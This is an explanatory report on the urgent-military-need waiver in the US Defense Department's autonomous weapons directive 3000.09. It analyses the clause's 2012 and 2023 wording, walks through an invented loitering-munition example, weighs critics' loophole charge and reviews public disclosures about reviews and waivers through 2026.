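# Urgent military need waivers in the US review of autonomous weapons

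## The senior review of autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it on January 25, 2023, and her version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds every part of the department but is not an act of Congress. Its central requirement is the senior review, in which three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding, when a weapon goes into operational use.

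The 2023 reissue changed less than its length suggests. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, counted 24 pages against 15 in 2012. But Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway. The official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2023 version in August 2026. By then a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 had ordered an update within 90 days, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Defining Autonomy*. (The department has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025.)

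### Purpose

The directive exists to reduce what the Pentagon calls unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An operator's mistake, a confusing display, a coding error or a lost radio link can cause an unintended engagement. An enemy can also cause one by hacking or jamming the weapon, feeding its sensors false signals, setting out decoys or tampering with parts in the supply chain. The Federation of American Scientists reported much the same causes when the 2012 version came out. In 2003, for example, launchers of the Patriot, the Army's air and missile defense system, fired in error.

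The 2023 version of the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing their risk "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This rules out reading the goal as zero failures, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, highlights the new definition in a line-by-line commentary in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but it assigns the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

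The directive does not put any type of weapon off limits, as Horowitz told reporters in 2023. It also does not require a "human in the loop", the common phrase for a person who authorizes each attack. Senior officers have publicly misstated this. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that a similar rule for lethal force against people was well within current policy. Gregory Allen of CSIS, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, called Pelini "simply wrong" and found no such requirement in any Pentagon policy. The mistake mattered because the directive expressly exempted from the senior review some of the counter-drone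 uses that Pelini thought it forbade.

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2018 government paper, according to which the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander can exercise human judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

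### Three kinds of weapon

The definitions turn on who selects the target. How clever the software is makes no difference.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks it. Allen uses the Harpy, which is decades old, to show that a weapon can be autonomous with traditional software and no machine learning.

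A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition made by AeroVironment. A human operator flew earlier versions for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. During that dive, the weapon could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed.

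An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop while it works. The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, has such a mode for salvos too large and fast for a crew to handle one missile at a time. The operators let the computer choose targets and fire, but they can step in. Such weapons still count as autonomous under the directive because they select their own targets, even though an operator can stop them.

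The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 version left undefined. The Department of Defense now defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class of targets, such as a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. Some cases remain hard to classify. Tan imagines a drone swarm that is sent to attack a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is far from clear that an operator has selected the tanks they hit.

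The directive's tests refer to how people intend to use a weapon, so its technical abilities alone do not determine its category. Anduril, a US defense company, makes the Altius drones, which by Tan's account can carry out an entire mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each strike, so in practice the Altius operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. The same drone may or may not need the senior review, depending on the modes its developers and users plan for. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions do not cover.

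### Weapons exempt from the senior review

Some things fall outside the directive altogether: cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines and unexploded ordnance. Among the weapons that it does cover, these skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets;
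- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming its electronics.

The defensive exemptions became broader in 2023. Under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. The current text lets the operator supervise over a network from somewhere else, and it adds the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Scharre found it odd that this new exemption lacks the limit to "time-critical or saturation attacks" that applies to the defense of bases and crewed platforms.

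Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight without senior approval provided that it did not target humans, although tanks usually have humans inside. An operator would still need to be able to stop the cannon, but the clause does not limit how far from the vehicle a defense may reach or how early it may begin.

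The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying, must make sure that the department's acquisition rules require written documentation of each exemption from the senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this requirement to a new box on a form. Before 2023, nothing in the acquisition process required anyone to consider whether a weapon needed the review.

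### The two approvals

For major programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision point at which a program moves from technology work to engineering a product. For smaller programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come before formal development and need no senior approval, as Horowitz stressed.

The armed service or agency that wants the weapon sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Three officials must all approve before development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before the weapon is fielded, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman must all approve it. The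 Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement for approval in cases of urgent military need.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | A demonstration with the real controls, training and doctrine |
| Time and area | A design that completes attacks within the commander's limits, or else breaks off or seeks operator input | No separate item |
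| Risk to non-targets | A design and a plan of use that account for it | No separate item |
| Operator controls | Part of the design for human judgment | Readable controls, clear feedback, and procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Failure and tampering | A design with safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity | Working protections, plus monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
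| Testing | Plans for tests under realistic conditions | Assessments under such conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use in line with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

At the first approval, officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans, but by the second they should have evidence to review. The table also shows two gaps at the fielding stage. The gap on time and area is smaller than it looks because a general rule elsewhere in the directive applies such limits to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre writes that, with geography added, the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either time or area.

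These rules provide more than one way to stop a weapon. If it cannot finish an attack within its limits, it must break off by itself or get further input from its operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating its functions. For weapons that use AI, the ethics principles add the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person end an attack already under way. If a drone has lost contact with its operator, its built-in limits have to stop the attack.

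Tests must include things an enemy might try. The amount of testing and the standard of proof should match the harm that could result from an unintended engagement or from outsiders interfering with the system. Systems must be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct bad behavior that appears only in operations. Scharre also points out that the testing requirement has softened. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, and since 2023 they have had to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

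A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Developers regularly retrain machine learning models as conditions change. In 2022, before this rule existed, Allen worried that requiring a full senior review for every retraining could make an already difficult approval impossible to get. He proposed at CSIS that the officials approve the retraining process itself and name in advance the new features that would trigger another review. The 2023 version instead requires another review only when the modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one. This exempts routine updates, but someone must still judge which updates are routine.

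### The working group, the lawyers and the testers

The 2023 version of the directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which tells a service, on request, whether a given weapon needs the senior review and what problems it is likely to meet there. Under the 2012 version, according to Scharre, it was not clear how to start a review or even whom to ask about one. The group also supports the senior officials during both reviews, but it has no vote. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair, and its members represent the offices for policy, research, acquisition, testing and AI, the department's general counsel, and several branches of the Joint Staff. All of them must be federal employees or active-duty service members.

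Outside observers agreed that this review process makes approval easier to get but disagreed about whether that is good. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision seemed meant to give program managers "a green light", since they would now know which criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". The criteria support her objection, because they cover whether a weapon will do what its commanders intend, safely and lawfully, but not whether the United States would be better off without it.

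A separate legal review covers every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that a service intends to buy or modify, including those exempt from the senior review. Lawyers must check that each weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Other directives also require this review, chiefly those on the law of war program and the acquisition system. In the senior review, the three officials confirm that the lawyers have finished the work due at that stage. A lawful weapon could still fail the senior review, for instance if trained operators cannot understand its controls.

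Exempt weapons must also be tested, regardless of how the department buys them. Engineers check that the hardware and software meet the specifications. Developmental tests follow during design, and then operational tests, which are trials under realistic conditions with ordinary troops. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, oversees the standards for those trials and judges the results for the programs that the office monitors. Later changes to a weapon's software require further tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. The three senior officials decide whether the evidence is good enough for the weapon under review, but they don't run the trials themselves. Nobody has to bring them the evidence for an exempt weapon, such as a missile defense system on a crewed ship.

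## The urgent-need waiver, clause by clause

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the entire senior review under paragraph 4.2 of the 2023 directive. In his line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) calls this one-sentence paragraph an "escape clause from the approval process entirely". A similar sentence in the 2012 directive stayed in force for ten years. The Department of Defense amended that directive in May 2017 but updated only office titles and references, leaving the waiver unchanged.

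### The two wordings

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Under Secretaries for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, and for Research and Engineering, "or" the Vice Chairman |
| Who decides | The Deputy Secretary | The Deputy Secretary |
| When | "in cases of urgent military operational need" | "In cases of urgent military need" |
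| What the waiver covers | "the requirements outlined in section 1 of this enclosure" | "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c" |
| Legal review | "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review" | No exception |

Some of the changes are administrative. The Pentagon split its acquisition and technology office in two in 2018, so the newer text names four officials instead of three. The military requester is now the Vice Chairman rather than the Chairman.

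The change from "and" to "or" matters more. On Scharre's reading, all three officials had to request a waiver together under the 2012 version, while since 2023 any one of them can, at least in theory, request one alone. The 2012 wording is ambiguous, since "and" can also mean that each of the three has the power, but Scharre led the group that drafted it. If he is right, the 2023 version removed a safeguard. In 2012, the same three officials would otherwise have reviewed the weapon, so a request meant that every reviewer accepted the urgency. Now an official who favors a weapon can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver even if the other reviewers object. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who has no vote on the approval required before development, can still request a waiver of it.

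Under the clause, only the four officials can request a waiver. An armed service or a combatant commander, the officer who runs operations in a region such as the Pacific, has to persuade one of them. Commanders have a channel for this because the directive makes them responsible for identifying, through the Chairman, needs that autonomous weapons might meet.

The deputy secretary then decides alone. The clause sets no deadline and no test beyond the urgent need. It also does not require the deputy secretary to hear from the other reviewers, the lawyers or the testers.

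The 2023 version also dropped the word "operational". In Pentagon buying rules, an "urgent operational need" is a commander's formal request for equipment in a current or expected conflict. The 2012 phrase came close to that term without citing those rules. "Urgent military need" is broader on its face, since it could cover a race to match a rival's new weapon when no commander has asked for anything. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter phrase, but they could have pointed to an existing definition. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, includes one from October 2022, three months before the reissue, on filling urgent operational needs quickly. The 2023 directive does not cite it.

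### What the deputy secretary can waive

In 2012 the requirement for senior approval appeared in both the main policy text and an enclosure that also held the officials' checklists. The waiver sentence cited only the enclosure, so a strict reader could have argued that the deputy secretary could waive the checklists but not the three officials' approval. The Department of Defense removed that ambiguity in 2023 by citing both Section 4, which holds the checklists, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the approvals. The waiver can therefore cover approval before development and before fielding, every item on the checklists, and the new review of a weapon that has changed substantially.

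The deputy secretary may waive either approval or both, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The wording also does not rule out a narrower waiver, such as one for a single item on a checklist.

The waiver's effect on the legal review is the hardest part of the clause to interpret. In 2012, the Department of Defense expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 clause omits that exception. Scharre's note on the clause does not mention the omission. Read literally, the clause now lets the deputy secretary waive the legal items on both checklists.

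That does not abolish the legal review, because the waiver covers only Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c. Paragraph 2.9.c, in the section on responsibilities, separately requires the services to carry out legal reviews. So do the Department of War's directives on acquisition and on the law of war, both of which it still listed in August 2026. The drafters may therefore have thought the old exception unnecessary.

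The safeguards around the legal review are weaker than before. No senior official has to confirm that the lawyers have finished before troops receive the weapon. The Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate the legal review of weapons that a service submits for senior approval, but may never see a weapon that skips that approval. The remaining requirement is department policy, so the department could change it without asking Congress.

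### What the clause leaves open

The directive's glossary does not define "urgent", though it defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator". The clause does not require that lives be at risk, that fighting be under way or that no reviewed weapon could do the job. Whoever grants the waiver also judges whether the need is urgent.

The clause does not require a waiver to expire. The deputy secretary could limit one to six months or to a single campaign, but a waiver without such a limit could outlast the emergency that justified it.

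No one has to carry out the skipped review later, either. The directive's rule on modified weapons might send a waived weapon back to the officials. The rule exempts routine updates to an approved weapon from the review, but a waived weapon was never approved. On a strict reading, its next version would count as a new weapon and need either the full senior review or another waiver. But a deputy secretary could write the first waiver broadly enough to cover later versions, since the clause does not forbid it.

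The clause sets no limits on use in the meantime, such as a cap on numbers, a restricted area or a rule that only specially trained units may fire the weapon. Commanders must use every autonomous weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and "approval", but a weapon fielded under a waiver has no approval whose terms they could follow. Paragraph 2.12.c also bars commanders from using weapons outside the exempt categories "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c", and the waiver clause does not mention paragraph 2.12.c. Read literally, these provisions would let the deputy secretary allow a service to field a weapon that commanders then could not use. The drafters can hardly have meant that, and in practice officials would presumably treat the waiver as the approval. If so, the waiver ought to specify which uses it covers.

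Finally, the clause does not require anyone to record or publish the request, the reasons or the decision. A service is supposed to document its decision that a weapon is exempt from review, but oddly, the directive requires no record when a waiver lets a weapon skip a review it does need. A separate law makes the Pentagon notify Congress of waivers, but the public cannot learn from the directive's own procedures whether anyone has used the clause.

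### Duties that still bind a waived weapon

The directive separately requires the service that builds the weapon to meet most of the standards the senior officials check, and the waiver does not lift those requirements. The service must still follow the rules on human judgment, limits in time and area, protection against tampering and clear controls, as well as the AI ethics principles if the weapon uses AI. It must also certify that the operators have had the right training.

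The testing rules in Section 3 also remain in force, and a service can't avoid them by choosing a faster way to buy. Scharre notes that they apply even to purchases that would not normally involve the Secretary of Defense's staff.

Some outside officials also keep a role. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering evaluates developmental testing for the risk of failures. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges the results for programs that office oversees, and the department's chief AI officer monitors the AI in such weapons and advises the Secretary. Any of them could warn about a waived weapon, but these paragraphs don't give them a veto.

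The clause lets the deputy secretary waive only the department's own requirements, so commanders and operators who use the weapon must still follow the law of war. They must also follow the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules.

On paper, a waiver removes few duties, but the service that wants the weapon no longer has to convince three senior officials, any one of whom could have stopped it. In the normal process, if a weapon fails to win approval, the directive's flow chart says "Do not develop or field the system." After a waiver, the service mostly judges for itself whether it has met its remaining duties.

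A waiver also removes the testing deadlines. Section 3 requires tests but sets no deadline for finishing them, and only the senior review makes the results a condition of fielding. A service with a waiver could field a weapon before finishing the tests and argue that it was complying with Section 3, although other acquisition rules might still prevent this.

Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", meaning people and objects it is not supposed to hit. This requirement has no close counterpart outside the waivable paragraphs. Scharre welcomed it in 2023 because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. The general duty to minimize failures and the law of war address some of the same risks, but waiving the review removes the specific instruction to examine the target-selection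 logic and the plan of use together with bystanders in mind.

### What the lawyers can catch

Since the legal review survives, it matters what lawyers look for. The Department of Defense (2017) explained this in written answers to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which had sent it a questionnaire about weapons reviews. There is no single reviewing body. Each service has its own lawyers and procedures, and the lawyers consider three questions:

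- Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
- Does it belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently?

If the weapon passes, the lawyers consider whether the law restricts how troops may use that type of weapon, as it does with mines, and compare the planned use with any restrictions.

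The legal review can stop a seriously flawed autonomous weapon. If a munition could not tell military targets from civilian ones at all, any use of it would break the rules on attacks, and the lawyers would have to call it inherently indiscriminate. They may also have useful evidence. The Navy rules in force in 2017 required a command requesting a legal review to describe exactly how it would use the weapon, compare its accuracy with that of similar weapons and hand over any test data.

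But the legal review is easy to pass, because the lawyers are mainly looking for weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Most weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. Whether a given attack is lawful usually depends on the facts of the operation, so the targeting rules generally do not decide whether the weapon itself is legal. Air Force instructions at the time excluded legal questions about a weapon's use from the review. According to the department's answers, however, if the service supplies a specific plan of use, the lawyers should generally check that plan against the targeting rules.

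None of the three questions is about human judgment. The Pentagon set that standard for itself, and a weapon could fall short of it without breaking any treaty. The questions cover reliability only in extreme cases. Suppose a munition finds the right target in clear weather but often attacks decoys. Three senior officials could refuse to field it for that reason, but a lawyer would probably find that troops could use it lawfully, with care.

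The lawyers also have limited power to insist on that care. A reviewing attorney can recommend training or rules of engagement but cannot, acting alone, attach conditions to the weapon's use. When the institute asked whether the reviewer's decision was binding, the Department of Defense replied only that buying an unlawful weapon would be inconsistent with its policy. The services keep the opinions on file and generally do not publish them. Some details have changed since 2017; for example, the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) replaced a 1979 regulation.

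Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that the legal review, the senior review and testing all draw on the same evidence. If a service hurries its tests to meet an urgent need, its lawyers will also have less evidence to work with.

### An invented example: a loitering munition in 60 days

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose the Army already has one that strikes only the vehicle an operator has picked. A commander facing rocket launchers that move every few minutes asks for a version that can search a valley, recognize a launcher with its camera and attack without further input. The commander wants it within 60 days.

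The new version needs the senior review. It selects its own targets, carries explosives, and hunts launchers rather than defending a base or vehicle, so no exemption applies. The Army also can't avoid the fielding approval by calling the weapon a prototype, because the 2023 definition of fielding covers prototypes that go into operational use.

On the normal path, the Army sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, and three officials verify seven items before formal development begins. After engineers build and test the new version, the Army submits it again, and three officials verify seven more items before any unit receives it for operations. The directive sets no minimum time, so in principle the Army could finish in 60 days if the officials answered at once, though the tests would be harder to fit in. Wood and Hamilton write that testing a machine learning system can take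 longer than its maker needs to develop the next version, and they think the senior review faces the most time pressure.

In the waiver scenario, the commander's request reaches the Vice Chairman, who, acting alone, asks the deputy secretary to waive both approvals. The deputy secretary grants the waiver on day five.

| Check | Normal path | Both approvals waived |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Advises the Army and supports the senior officials | Can still advise the Army, but has no review to support |
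| Approval before development | Three officials must agree | Lost |
| Risks to non-targets | Officials check the design and the plan of use | Lost as a separate check |
| Preliminary legal review | Officials confirm it before development | Lost as a condition of starting |
| Test plans | Officials check them before development | Lost as a condition of starting; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation still approves operational test plans for programs under that office's oversight |
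| Human judgment, and limits on time and area | Officials check the design, then a demonstration of human judgment | Kept as an Army duty; no senior confirmation |
| Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity | Officials check the design, then the working protections | Kept as an Army duty; no senior confirmation |
| Developmental and operational tests | Officials check the results before fielding | Kept, but the directive sets no finishing date |
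| Quick reprogramming | Officials check that tests have demonstrated it | Kept as a required test, because the weapon uses AI |
| Controls, training and doctrine | Officials check them before fielding | Kept; the Army certifies its own operators' training |
| AI ethics principles | Officials check plans, then use | Kept; no senior confirmation |
| Full legal review | Officials confirm it before fielding | Kept as an Army duty; no senior confirmation |
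| Approval before fielding | Three officials must agree | Lost |
| Monitoring after fielding | Officials check that a system for it exists | Kept as an Army duty |
| Law of war and rules of engagement | Bind commanders and operators | Kept |
| New review after a substantial change | Both approvals again | Unclear; depends on how far the waiver extends |

Suppose that on day 50 a test shows that the munition sometimes mistakes civilian fuel trucks for launchers at dusk. On the normal path, the three officials would see that result before fielding. They could refuse approval or withhold it until engineers fixed the problem. With the waiver, the Army would decide. Its lawyers would probably not call the weapon inherently indiscriminate, since it works well by day. They could recommend using it only in daylight, and a careful commander might order that. But nobody outside the Army and the commander's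 own chain would have to agree that this restriction was enough.

The example also suggests that a waiver may save less time than it seems to, because the Army must do the tests either way. Waiving the officials' approval helps if they are slow to give it, but if the tests are slow, the Army can meet the 60-day target only by fielding the munition before they are finished. It could do so because the tests have no deadline. A deputy secretary who wanted speed without that risk could waive only the approval before development and keep the one before fielding. The engineers could then start at once, and three officials would still see the fuel-truck result.

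### The loophole charge

In a 2023 critique of the new directive, Human Rights Watch counted the waiver among "significant loopholes" carried over from 2012. It was most concerned about autonomous weapons that target people, which the directive allows if they pass the senior review. Because the deputy secretary can waive that review, the directive does not firmly prevent the military from fielding such a weapon before a senior panel has examined it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the United States to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. The clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* also criticized how little transparency there was.

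A defender of the waiver might object that "loophole" suits a ban better than a review. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, points out that Human Rights Watch had mistaken the 2012 version for a moratorium, although it banned no type of weapon. She describes the senior review as an addition to the checks that every weapon faces. A waived weapon would still face those ordinary checks. This describes the process fairly but doesn't fully answer the criticism. The Pentagon added the senior review because it thought some autonomous weapons needed more than the ordinary checks, and a waiver removes it for just those weapons.

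The clause's defenders can also point out that the deputy secretary makes the decision. The deputy outranks the under secretaries who conduct the review, answers for the whole department and can't pass the blame to a program office, all of which discourages casual use of the waiver. This constraint was stronger in 2012 if the three reviewers had to request the waiver together. A deputy secretary acting on one official's request may be accountable, but is also more likely to miss a flaw that a skeptical colleague would have raised.

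Defenders of the waiver have a third reply, which is that Human Rights Watch described urgent military need as one example of the circumstances that allow a waiver, when it is the only one in the text. They could add that nobody can list emergencies in advance, and that a tight definition might exclude the very case the clause is meant for. But because the text doesn't define the term, the deputy secretary decides how narrowly to apply it, and the 2023 version loosened the wording.

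The legal review, still required under a waiver, is probably the best answer to the fear of plainly unlawful weapons. It is much less reassuring about lawful weapons that are unreliable or hard to control, the kind of problem the senior review was set up to find.

The Pentagon could accept both of Human Rights Watch's requests and keep the waiver. It could define urgency, put an end date on each waiver, require the skipped review within a set time and record the reasons in writing, and a deputy secretary could still grant a waiver within a day.

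## What is publicly known about reviews and waivers since 2012

No completed senior reviews or urgent-need waivers are publicly known from November 2012 to December 2026. This is based only on disclosures by officials, congressional researchers and reporters, and officials have disclosed very little since 2023.

### The 2019 statement

In early 2019 the Army asked companies for ideas on ATLAS, a targeting system meant to help the crews of ground combat vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand, and headlines about "killing machines" followed. In Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), a reporter raised the possibility that secret programs with lethal AI were hidden under the waiver clause. Elissa Smith, a Pentagon spokesperson, replied, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", which the reporter took as a denial.

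Four years later Breaking Defense pointed out that Smith's sentence could be true for either of two reasons. Perhaps no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, so none needed the review. Or a weapon may have needed it but received a waiver from the deputy secretary, so it was no longer "required" to undergo the review.

The first history, in which the Pentagon granted no waiver, is more likely. If Smith was answering a question about waivers, the reply would have been badly misleading if one had been granted. Allen, a former senior AI official at the Pentagon, wrote for CSIS in 2022 that no organization in the department had tried to pass the review, and took this as proof of how demanding it was. In early 2023 the most advanced candidates, such as the Navy's uncrewed Sea Hunter and Overlord ships, were still experiments, which don't need senior approval. This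 evidence doesn't fully rule out a waiver, because a service that went straight to the deputy secretary for one would not have tried the review either.

Even on the first reading, Smith's figure of zero is a count of decisions, and some weapons may never have had one because the acquisition process did not yet require it. Someone who read the directive more strictly might have sent some of them to the three officials for review.

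Human Rights Watch quotes a Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing, first issued in March 2019 and updated in November 2022, according to which no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review. CRS drew this from the premise that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Its finding seems to support Smith's but adds little to it, because CRS was reporting a lack of public information.

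### The refusals of 2023

On January 30, 2023, five days after Hicks reissued the directive, a Pentagon official briefed campaign groups. They asked whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 version. According to Human Rights Watch, the official said the department was constantly discussing which systems "maybe should or should not be reviewed", but he could not comment on individual weapons.

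Reporters got the same reply for the rest of the year. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, Horowitz acknowledged "lots of conversations" about different systems but would not discuss any of them. A spokesperson also declined to comment in September. When the reporter asked again whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapon, and whether silence was its official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason. In November, a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

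In August 2023, a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process", referring to the process in the directive, and that the details were "not unclassified". This seems to be the closest any official has come to confirming a review, but the remark is ambiguous. The specialist may have meant that senior officials were examining a weapon, or only that the new working group was operating.

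The refusals to give a number since 2019 could mean that a first review or a first waiver took place in or before 2023, but a blanket rule against comment would explain them just as well. Smith had given a number without naming any weapon, and if it was still zero in 2023, the department could have repeated it and revealed little. Once the number reaches one, rivals could learn from it that the United States has a weapon that needed the review. Under a blanket rule, however, officials would have to refuse even if the number was still zero, because the rule only protects secrets if they also apply it when they have nothing to hide.

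### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a program that looked likely to test the directive. It was meant to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, mainly to keep pace with China. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes these systems as "attritable", meaning cheap enough that the military can tolerate losing them. Hicks sponsored the program and, as deputy secretary, could have waived the senior review for its weapons.

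Hicks gave no hint of that in public. She called the policy on autonomous weapons clear and well established, and in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023) she said that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop". That statement does not rule out autonomous weapons, because a commander who launches one is also responsible for it, even though the weapon picks the target. Hicks also said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which does not exclude the possibility that some of them are. In Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program*, the groups asked her and the Secretary of Defense to state that Replicator would not involve autonomous weapons.

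In February 2024, an official working on Replicator said that her team was in close contact with the Pentagon's policy office about how the directive applied, so that any weapons in the program could be "developed, fielded and scaled with responsible speed" (DefenseScoop, 2024). This was a commitment to follow the directive, including its review for any weapon that needed one, but the statement does not show whether any weapon did.

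The first purchases may not have needed review. They included the Switchblade 600, other drones, uncrewed surface vessels and counter-drone systems, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The Switchblade attacks a target that an operator has selected. Counter-drone weapons often qualify for the exemption for supervised defense of bases and ships. It is harder to tell whether the vessels needed review without knowing whether they carry weapons and who chooses the targets.

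A second batch, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) also described, included software to "enhance the autonomy and resilience of other Replicator systems". Inkstick, summarizing a CRS report, mentioned seven unnamed software vendors working on swarming, autonomous navigation and responses to changing threats. Software that let an attacking swarm choose its own targets would trigger the directive's senior review, but better navigation alone would not. It is not publicly clear whether any of the Replicator software lets a swarm do this.

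In August 2024 Hicks said that the first units had finished their training and were operating Replicator systems in several regions, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024). Responsible Statecraft reported that the Pentagon later struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack, and that the Defense Innovation Unit handed the program to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was supposed to meet its goals within two years. A waiver only removes an approval, so it would not have helped much with the software problem.

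No review or waiver of a Replicator weapon has come to light.

### Drones in the Iran war

US forces first used the LUCAS drone (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) in combat on February 28, 2026, in strikes on Iran. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone, meaning it destroys itself when it hits its target. Its designers reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed-136, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). On July 12, US forces used one-way attack sea drones for the first time, also in strikes on Iran, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026).

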